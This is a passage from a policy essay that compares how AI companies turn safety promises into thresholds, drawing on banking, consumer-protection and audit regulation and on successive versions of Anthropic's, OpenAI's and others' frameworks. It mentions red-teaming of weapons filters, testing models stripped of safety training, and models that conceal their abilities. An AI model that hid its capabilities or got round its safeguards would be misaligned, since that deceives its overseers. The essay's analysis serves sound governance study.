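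The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, estimated in 2003 that section 404 would cost the average company $91,000 a year, not counting auditors' fees. In a 2005 survey of 217 companies by Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, the average first-year cost was $4.36 million, including about $1.3 million in auditors' fees. The surveyed companies were larger than average, but this explains only part of the gap.

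AS 2 required auditors to report a weakness if there was a "more than remote" likelihood that it would let a serious error through. The PCAOB had meant this to match an existing accounting term for events that are reasonably possible, but some auditors took it to cover much less likely events. AS 5, which replaced AS 2 in 2007, changed the phrase to "reasonable possibility", which kept the intended threshold but was harder to misread. People drafting AI thresholds could catch such problems early by giving several evaluators the same test results and checking whether they agree on which results cross the threshold.

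AS 5 also directed auditors to start with the accounts most likely to contain a serious error and work down from there. They no longer had to give a separate opinion on the managers' assessment, and they could rely more on other people's work. In 2009, the SEC reported that the average total cost of complying with section 404 had fallen from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after the changes, a drop of 19%. The saving was much smaller than many companies had hoped for.

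### What the audits found

In the first year of the audits, about one in six companies disclosed at least one serious weakness. But in a 2012 article, the accounting researchers Sarah Rice and David Weber examined companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only about a third had disclosed the weakness while the accounts were wrong. Most of the others had told investors that their controls were effective.

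Disclosing a weakness doesn't guarantee that a company will fix it either. In 2019, the SEC took action against four companies that had reported serious weaknesses in their controls for at least seven years in a row without fixing them. Penalties in this area have been modest. In 2016, for example, the energy company Magnum Hunter paid $250,000 for not properly evaluating its controls.

Small companies have never had to undergo the auditor's check. Congress made their exemption permanent in 2010, and the SEC extended it to more companies in 2020. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in 2017 that the exemption had saved small companies $388 million in audit fees, but that some of them had lost a total of $719 million in earnings by leaving weak controls in place. The second figure is less certain, because researchers can observe audit fees but have to estimate what a company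 would have earned with better controls. Costs that are easy to measure, such as audit fees, tend to get more attention even when they are smaller.

### Measurement, access and who pays for mistakes

Capital was the easiest of the three to specify because it is an amount of money and thousands of past loans show how often borrowers default. Fair treatment has no unit, but regulators can count complaints and compare claims with premiums. Controls are harder still, since a company with poor controls may produce correct accounts for years. AI companies can measure how often a safeguard blocks a harmful request, but they have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of the next one. Basel II is therefore a warning against simply trusting a company's claim that the probability of catastrophe is below a stated level.

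Bank supervisors work with the same banks year after year and can demand their internal records. This access didn't prevent the 2008 crisis, but it later let supervisors compare banks' models and see how much the models differed. The FCA can also demand sales and claims data. The PCAOB mostly oversees auditors rather than companies, and it inspects the largest audit firms every year. The White House accord promises auditors too, but its reported terms include no comparable body to inspect them.

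The cost of a mistake fell on different people in each case. Shareholders gained while banks held too little capital, but taxpayers had to rescue several banks. PPI sellers eventually paid for their misconduct, though often years after the managers responsible had collected their bonuses. Under AS 2, companies paid for excessive testing straight away and could measure the cost.

Regulators corrected AS 2 in three years, while the Basel Committee took sixteen to replace Basel I. One possible reason is that companies notice a requirement that is too strict as soon as they have to pay for it, and can lobby against it, whereas the people endangered by a lax requirement may not know about it until something goes wrong. Most of the harm from a dangerous AI model would also fall on outsiders, so drafters can expect much more pressure to loosen a threshold than to tighten it. One safeguard is to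 require the same published evidence for either change.

| Step | Bank capital | Fair treatment | Internal controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 1983: US Congress tells regulators to ensure "adequate" capital; July 1988: Basel I sets 8% | December 2001: UK firms must treat customers fairly | 1977: US law requires sufficient accounting controls; July 2002: section 404 |
| Guidance | June 2004: Basel II; December 2010: Basel III | 2006: six outcomes; August 2010: handling of PPI complaints | March 2004: AS 2; 2007: AS 5 |
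| Early penalty | December 1992: US law begins to restrict banks below the minimum | 2006: Regency Mortgage Corporation fined £56,000 | 2016: Magnum Hunter pays $250,000 |
| Leading judgment | 1983: *Bellaire*, on an order to hold more capital | 20 April 2011: *British Bankers Association v FSA*, on principles and rules | 1983: *World-Wide Coin*, on what counts as sufficient |
| Recent detail | 1 January 2027: UK rules, including the floor on models, take effect | 31 July 2023: Consumer Duty takes effect | 2020: SEC exempts more small companies from the auditor's check |

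## Turning a promise into thresholds inside the company

Under the Seoul commitments, each AI company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, whereas banks had an international committee to decide how much capital was adequate. What counts as intolerable therefore depends on documents that a few people inside the company write and can later change.

### From a threat to a decision

A company has to turn a general fear into instructions that its staff can follow when a new model finishes training. This usually takes seven steps. The table applies them to known chemical and biological weapons, using Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current when Anthropic updated its list of versions on 2 December 2026.

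| Step | Known chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Choose a threat | Someone uses a model to make a weapon of a known type |
| Describe how harm would come about | A person or small team with basic technical training gets past the model's safeguards, or steals the model, and follows its advice |
| Name the capability | Helping such people to obtain and use a weapon |
| Pick tests | Left open; Anthropic reports its tests and results every three to six months |
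| Set the threshold | The model helps "significantly", and the weapon has "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Attach safeguards | Filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first set, limits on who can bypass them, constant attempts to break them, and security against theft |
| Say who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |

Biological weapons are an obvious threat to include, but companies have to leave other dangers out. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A serious danger that nobody can measure fails this test. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI studies some less understood dangers separately, including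 models that conceal their abilities.

The description of how harm would happen determines which tests are worth running. A written exam for the model is informative if attackers mainly lack knowledge, but if they mainly lack laboratory skill, a model could pass the exam and still be little use to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also required testers to assume that attackers might steal a model or get round its safeguards. This meant testing the model without its safety training and with the tools a realistic attacker could afford, since testing only the public version will underestimate the danger.

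Even careful tests may not settle how risky a model is. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

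Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The company has applied stronger safeguards to some models on this basis, without being sure that the safeguards were needed. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2026 when it announced that it could not "rule out" that a model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. This approach puts the burden of proof on the company, as European data protection law does.

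The last step is to specify who decides, which the Seoul phrase "would be deemed" left open. At Anthropic, two executives decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear.

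Anthropic hasn't defined "severe" numerically. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", and separate documents cover legal definitions. The policy also sets no probability of catastrophe above which a risk becomes intolerable.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. These are its versions and their main changes, according to the company's own changelog.

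| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A written case that a model is far from each threshold, in place of fixed tests; a longer interval between tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Less protection required against theft by insiders |
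| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; no unilateral commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Another revision of the AI research threshold; fewer staff entitled to see full risk reports |

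The first version of Anthropic's policy contained several numbers, which made lapses easy to identify. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Its tests in one area also hadn't been designed to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexible policies. Version 2.0 extended the three months to six and replaced the numerical margin with informal estimates. Both changes may have been sensible, but they also reduced the number of lapses outsiders could find.

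The threshold for novel weapons later became more precise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a model crosses it only if a well-funded team could use it, from designing the weapon to releasing it, in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. According to the footnotes, the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and "otherwise" means with only the best AI models of 2023.

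Two evaluators are more likely to agree on whether a model meets the new wording than the old. The new wording covers more weapons, because the damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19. But a model that greatly speeds up part of the work might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one. Anthropic's public safety roadmap still had the old wording in October 2026, so a reader could find two different thresholds for the same danger on the company's website.

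The rule about uncertain test results became looser. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to discuss in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, but not to treat a model as dangerous whenever it can't show otherwise. This makes little difference for known weapons, because Anthropic already applies the relevant safeguards to its most powerful models. It could matter much more for the higher thresholds, where the company may be uncertain for a long time and the safeguards are more expensive.

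### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and it introduced ASL-3 for models that might help with weapons. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic couldn't provide, the company would not train an equally capable or stronger one. If a model reached that point during training, Anthropic promised to "pause training" until the security was in place and sufficient.

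The promise had exceptions. Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection, and it expected to rarely need anything stronger. It could also lower its requirements if a rival was less careful. Even so, an employee could point to a sentence that required training to stop.

Version 3.0 removed that sentence. This version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong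 safety measures, and Anthropic's own are weaker.

Neither commitment covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then be free to continue. Since version 3.1, it has said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that still leaves the decision to Anthropic.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: ambiguous test results had weakened its public case that the risks were high, governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It could have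 kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels in a way that made them easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

These reasons don't all support the change equally well. Ambiguous tests make it harder to persuade governments, but version 2.2 already specified how Anthropic should handle them. The argument about rivals is stronger, because a pause by one company might achieve little. But that argument supports a promise to pause when doing so would reduce overall risk, and the two remaining commitments cover only some of those cases. The problem of impossible safeguards had not yet arisen, since Anthropic had found ASL-3 feasible at reasonable cost. Anthropic gave up the promise before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been hardest.

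Critics also objected that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many had done so "when making important decisions". Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause clause can't easily undo that choice. The Centre for the Governance of AI was more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it judged that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. But it warned that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

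*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by a person who helped develop the original idea with METR in 2023, explains that one goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic says the policy had this effect on its work on weapons filters. But part of the urgency came from the threat that a model could not go ahead without safeguards, whereas missing a goal under the new policy is mainly embarrassing.

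The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic mentioned in version 2.2 but not in version 3.4. Companies that signed them agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for competition. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can acknowledge that a model poses a significant risk and still go ahead if it explains why the benefits justify this. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. If so, "intolerable" can come to mean "worse than letting rivals get ahead", which is a much weaker promise than most readers would have understood in 2024.

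### A roadmap goal with a date and a test

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't consider "hard commitments". One goal turns a vague aim, "world-class" red-teaming, into something measurable. Red-teaming here means attempts by Anthropic's own staff and systems to break through its safeguards. Anthropic already ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways through those safeguards.

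Anthropic's *Previous goals* records a goal to build an internal method that finds ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all of its bounty participants combined. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027, and reported on 19 October that it had completed it on 6 October. Its automated system had attacked three generations of filters using eight questions from the bounties. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. This took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

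This is far more specific than "world-class", but the wording left Anthropic several choices:

- Anthropic wrote the report that decided whether it had succeeded.
- The test was whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", without saying whether this meant more attacks, worse ones or more varied ones. Anthropic compared the best attack on each question, so its system could win every comparison and still miss kinds of attack that people had found.
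- The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covered only filters for biological ones.
- Anthropic chose which bounties to use. At least one of its earlier programmes, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, admitted new participants by invitation, so the human side of such a comparison depends partly on whom the company lets in.

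Twenty-three wins and a tie is still good evidence that the system can outperform people at the kind of attack bounties reward. It doesn't show that the filters are secure, because the goal was to find weaknesses, not fix them. A stricter test would set the questions and scoring method in advance and have an outsider judge the result.

Anthropic had also planned to check systematically, by 1 October, that it was training its models in line with its published constitution, which describes how they should behave. It retired the goal on 19 October, explaining that one of the checks had found nothing its other reviews had missed, and admitting that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended. Readers know this only because the company keeps an archive of its old goals.

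### The same threat at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The table compares Anthropic's threshold for known weapons with the closest thresholds in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks. OpenAI's are from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's are from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
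|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful" assistance | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | Reference scenarios |

All three thresholds depend on an undefined amount of help. In principle, Google DeepMind's "expected harm" at least combines the size of a harm with its probability, but the company gives no figure for either.

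How much help a new model adds depends on what it is compared with. If free models already give novices a lot of help, a new model may add little to what novices can do today but a great deal to what they could do in 2021. A company that uses a fixed year as its baseline can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to the previous one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy compared models with the online resources of 2023 and assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year. Version 3.4 gives no baseline for known weapons.

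Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that it is still "very unclear" how much assurance would be enough. AiNews reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic also ties its safety measures to those of its rivals.

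### Telling adaptation from weakening

Companies often describe changes to their frameworks as learning, and sometimes they are right. A reader can start to check by looking for a case that the old wording covered and the new wording doesn't. SaferAI's researchers found that two companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation. Anthropic's changes are easier to check than theirs because it keeps a changelog and publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its recent versions. But there is no such comparison for version 3.0, which made the most important changes, so readers have to compare it with the previous version themselves.

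The change to insider security in version 2.2 clearly removes such a case. From May 2025, ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against a sophisticated employee who tried to steal a model. Thefts backed by a foreign state were already excluded. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting round the filters than from theft. That reason is based on the threat, which counts in the company's favour, though one thief could also publish a model for many people to use. But Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month, so it relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it, and readers have reason to want more evidence than usual.

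The longer interval between tests is more plausibly an adaptation. Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its teams to rush. Readers can check this explanation by seeing whether the tests became more thorough after the change, because if they didn't, the company only tested less often.

The threshold for AI research is harder to judge, because each revision made it clearer but also changed what counts as crossing it. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that progress from 2018 to 2024 had been equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 35 each year. A model would cross the threshold if two years of such progress happened in one, a factor of 35², or roughly 1,000. Version 3.4 drops this figure. It compares current progress with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. If the normal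 factor were 9 a year, the threshold would be a factor of about 81 in one year.

Version 3.4 also says that Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed if AI merely keeps progress constant when it would otherwise have slowed, even if the pace is double what it would have been without AI. The company reasons that constant progress may well continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. The distinction is sensible, but outsiders can't easily check a baseline that depends on the company's own expectations. The wording soon mattered, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, based on what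 it expected from future models.

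## Comparing with what other AI companies do

When a company promises "adequate" safeguards without defining the word, its competitors' practices suggest what the promise can reasonably require. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments invited this comparison when they agreed to follow "current best practices".

Other companies' practices can help define a vague term in a commitment, but they can't remove an explicit requirement. The Seoul commitments expressly require thresholds, so a company that signed them but set no thresholds can't defend itself by pointing to other signatories that also set none.

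### Lining up the clauses

A useful comparison takes four steps:

1. Collect the current version of each company's framework and note its date, since companies revise them often.
2. Choose one subject and put every company's clause on it side by side.
3. Separate what nearly all the companies do from what only one or two do.
4. Check whether companies that use the same word also apply the same test.

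The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements* study quotes enough of twelve companies' frameworks to compare how they treat biological weapons. All but Cohere, whose framework focuses on risks to its business customers, covered them. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed the manipulation of people. A company would therefore be out of step with its peers if it ignored biological weapons but not if it ignored manipulation, regardless of how large the two risks actually are.

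The fourth step is easy to skip. OpenAI and Microsoft both call their top two levels of biological risk "High" and "Critical", but they set different thresholds for them.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful" help with a known threat | It lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work on a threat without human help |
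| Microsoft | It gives a moderately skilled person meaningful help with a known threat, or an expert with a new one | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |

A model that made it much easier for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon would be "Critical" at Microsoft, but might only be "High" at OpenAI. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft's lowest level covers models that reveal only what is already public, and the amount of public information grows every year. Counting the companies with a "High" threshold would therefore overstate how much they agree.

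### What METR counted

METR published the first edition of its study in August 2024, when only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks, and described what the three had in common. In March 2025, METR looked for the same nine elements in twelve companies' frameworks and repeated the count that December.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | None |
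| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | None |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Nvidia added |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 | None |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI removed |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and Nvidia added |
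| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | 12 | None |

By December, all twelve companies had written something about safeguards, accountability and updates. The rarest element was a commitment to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their capabilities. That is a serious gap, because a threshold doesn't help much if the tests miss what a model can do. Six frameworks contained all nine elements, up from five in March, while Cohere's had only four.

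These counts don't measure how strong a commitment is. xAI and Meta count equally as having thresholds, but the passage METR quotes for xAI describes thresholds that the company "may utilize", while Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk.

The list of elements also comes from the first three frameworks, so those three companies were bound to do well on it. METR noted that xAI and Magic relied much more on numerical benchmarks than most of the others, but the table has no row for practices like that.

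The rise between the two editions also doesn't necessarily mean that companies promised more. METR's separate index of frameworks gives no update date for Cohere's or Nvidia's framework, so METR may have read the same text differently the second time. xAI did replace a draft with a final version, which gained two elements and lost one.

### Signatories without a framework

METR covered only the twelve companies that wrote a framework, which makes the industry look more uniform than it is. All twelve described safeguards on deployed models, but the other eight Seoul signatories, including all three from China (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI), had published no comparable framework.

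The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, checked two of the eight more recently in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, the index found that Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Mistral still had no framework.

The result can depend on which peers a company is compared with. Z.ai looks normal next to the other Chinese signatories, since none of the three has a framework, but it is in the minority among all the signatories. A company may also do safety work that it doesn't publish, which outsiders can't use to interpret anyone's promise. For example, Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek, which didn't sign at Seoul, has tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. The fairest comparison is probably with companies whose models are about equally capable, wherever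 they are based, because the danger depends on the model.

### Why the frameworks look alike

If twelve companies had studied the risks independently and reached the same answer, their agreement would be good evidence for it. But organisations often become alike for other reasons. *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a 1983 article by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field resemble one another, even when the shared practice doesn't make them work better. All three are visible in AI.

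Coercion comes from governments and from other organisations that a company depends on. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. Companies subject to the same laws will tend to write about the same subjects in the same order.

Organisations that are unsure what to do often copy others that seem to know. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the safety commitments Chinese companies signed in December 2024 used language similar to the Seoul text, including promises to test for severe threats and to be open about what models can do. The similarity may not be pure imitation, since a state-backed industry alliance organised the signing.

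Professional norms spread through specialists who share training and contacts. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023 and worked with Anthropic on the first one. In 2025 it released *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template that any company may copy. The template draws mainly on the EU's code and, to a lesser extent, on METR's own study of common elements. Elements that were common in 2025 may therefore become more common partly because METR counted them, so future counts will be weaker evidence that companies chose those elements independently.

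The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, spreads norms in a similar way. In 2024, it published a brief listing the components of a safety framework. In 2025, it announced an agreement to share information on flaws that could undermine a model's safety, attempts to misuse or break into models, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the Forum didn't identify the companies or the kinds of incident involved. The agreement may help members prepare for the same dangers, but it doesn't help outsiders learn what careful companies do.

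### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive believes competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push the others to match it.

His main evidence comes from hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect. He thinks people underestimate these pressures because they are quiet and uncoordinated.

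The mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. He also has an obvious reason to believe that Anthropic's example improves the industry. He acknowledges a drawback of the strategy. It works best for the company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

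Promises to pause are a harder test, because a company that keeps one could lose its position. In December 2025, METR counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies with conditions for halting development. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made them depend on what competitors do. Any objections from recruits and customers weren't strong enough to prevent this.

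Both observations could be true if the race to the top works mainly for practices that are easy to copy. A company can add a board committee or publish a test method without delaying a product. Similarly, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to making "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying a model in the meantime.

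Amodei proposes legislation as well as a race to the top. It would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. In the same essay, he calls the race to the bottom "very real". Anthropic has also voluntarily agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some frameworks allow a company to loosen its safety requirements if a competitor is careless. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when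 the framework came out. The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If attackers can already get what they need from a competitor's model, strict filters at OpenAI will inconvenience honest users and stop few attacks.

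But the conditions constrain OpenAI least when they matter most, after a competitor releases a less protected model. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks 80%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 85% and still be more protective. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because attackers would use the other model anyway. If the competitor then improved its filters beyond 85%, the fourth condition would call for OpenAI to raise its own again, but the conditions set no deadline.

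Anthropic's current policy, unlike OpenAI's, has no clause that lowers a particular safeguard after a competitor's release, but it lets Anthropic justify going ahead with a risky model partly by pointing to the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Those explanations would give outsiders more to examine than OpenAI's clause does, though OpenAI's clause sets a clearer limit on how far safeguards can fall.

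Anthropic gives the same reason for this as for dropping its promise to pause: if only careful developers hold back, careless ones will set the pace. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened its policy in anticipation of careless competitors.

Someone drafting a clause of this kind could limit the damage by requiring the company to name the competing model and publish the evidence that it is dangerous. The exception could also expire after, say, 90 days unless the company justified it again.

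### Whether the common level is high enough

A comparison can show that a company does less than its peers, but not whether the peers do enough. In its March 2025 edition, METR noted no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. A company that copied its peers' best clause on every point would still have scored only 54% on SaferAI's criteria. Courts in negligence cases likewise treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof of it.

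The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies against absolute standards, so a company can't improve its grade just because its competitors get worse. Anthropic got the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-. No company got more than a D+ on existential safety, which includes plans for keeping highly advanced AI under control. The grades still depend on what the panel considers good enough, and another panel might be more lenient.

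Interpreting the Seoul clause only by what other companies do would make the promise weaker than its wording. Nine of the twelve frameworks define thresholds by what a model can do, but none gives a figure for the probability of harm that a company would accept. An interpreter could conclude that companies can define "intolerable" without stating a probability, just because none has stated one. Deciding how much risk is tolerable takes evidence from outside the industry, such as the risk levels that regulators accept for aircraft or nuclear plants, and the views of the people who would bear the harm.

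## Writing a technical standard

Standards bodies let outsiders, such as academics, trade unions and consumer groups, help decide what an industry's promises require. Two committees do much of the standards work for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the global one, SC 42. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC set up theirs, JTC 21, in June 2021.

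### From a request to a clause

A European standard that supports a law starts with a European Commission request that lists the legal requirements to cover. A working group of experts drafts the clauses, and national standards bodies invite public comments on the draft. The experts revise it, and the national bodies normally hold a final vote. After publication, the Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard maps each legal requirement to the clauses that cover it.

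The European Commission explains that once a standard is cited, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law, and the authorities have to prove a breach. The first AI standard to get this far was EN 18286, which covers quality management for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement.

| Step | EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| Request | May 2023, revised in 2025 |
| Public comments | From autumn 2025 |
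| Final vote | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | July 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

The date of the vote comes from CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the date of citation comes from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

The hardest part is turning a general duty into clauses that an assessor can check. Suppose a law requires "effective human oversight". A working group could require the company to name the people who can stop the system, show them certain warnings, and test twice a year that the stop control works within five seconds. An assessor can check the first clause against a document, the second on a screen and the third with a stopwatch.

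This kind of precision is on the Commission's checklist for standards. Clauses should "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and tests should be reproducible. Officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025. In 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

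### Who takes part and who pays

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, and employers usually pay for their time. This favours large companies, which can afford to send someone to meetings for years. The EU partly offsets this with grants. In an average year, it gives €1.37 million to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. The grants cover these groups' work on standards for all kinds of products, and AI is a small part of that work.

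Some of these groups have real influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly seems to follow the AI work from a distance.

Committees try to reach consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from any important interest on a substantial issue. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but a determined minority still has a lot of power to weaken a clause. Suppose a consumer group proposes that safety filters must block 99% of dangerous requests. One company objects because its filters block only 95%, and another says the test doesn't suit its products. The committee could argue for another year, or it could let each company set its own target, write it down and check that it has met it. Everyone can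 accept self-set targets because they don't require anyone's filters to improve.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes

The 99% clause belongs in a performance standard, which requires a result, while the compromise belongs in a management-system standard, which requires a process. Europe's standard for bicycle helmets, EN 1078, is mostly a performance standard. A laboratory can test a helmet without knowing how the factory is run. It drops the helmet, with a dummy head inside, onto a flat anvil at about 5.4 metres per second, and the head's peak deceleration must not exceed 250 times the force of gravity.

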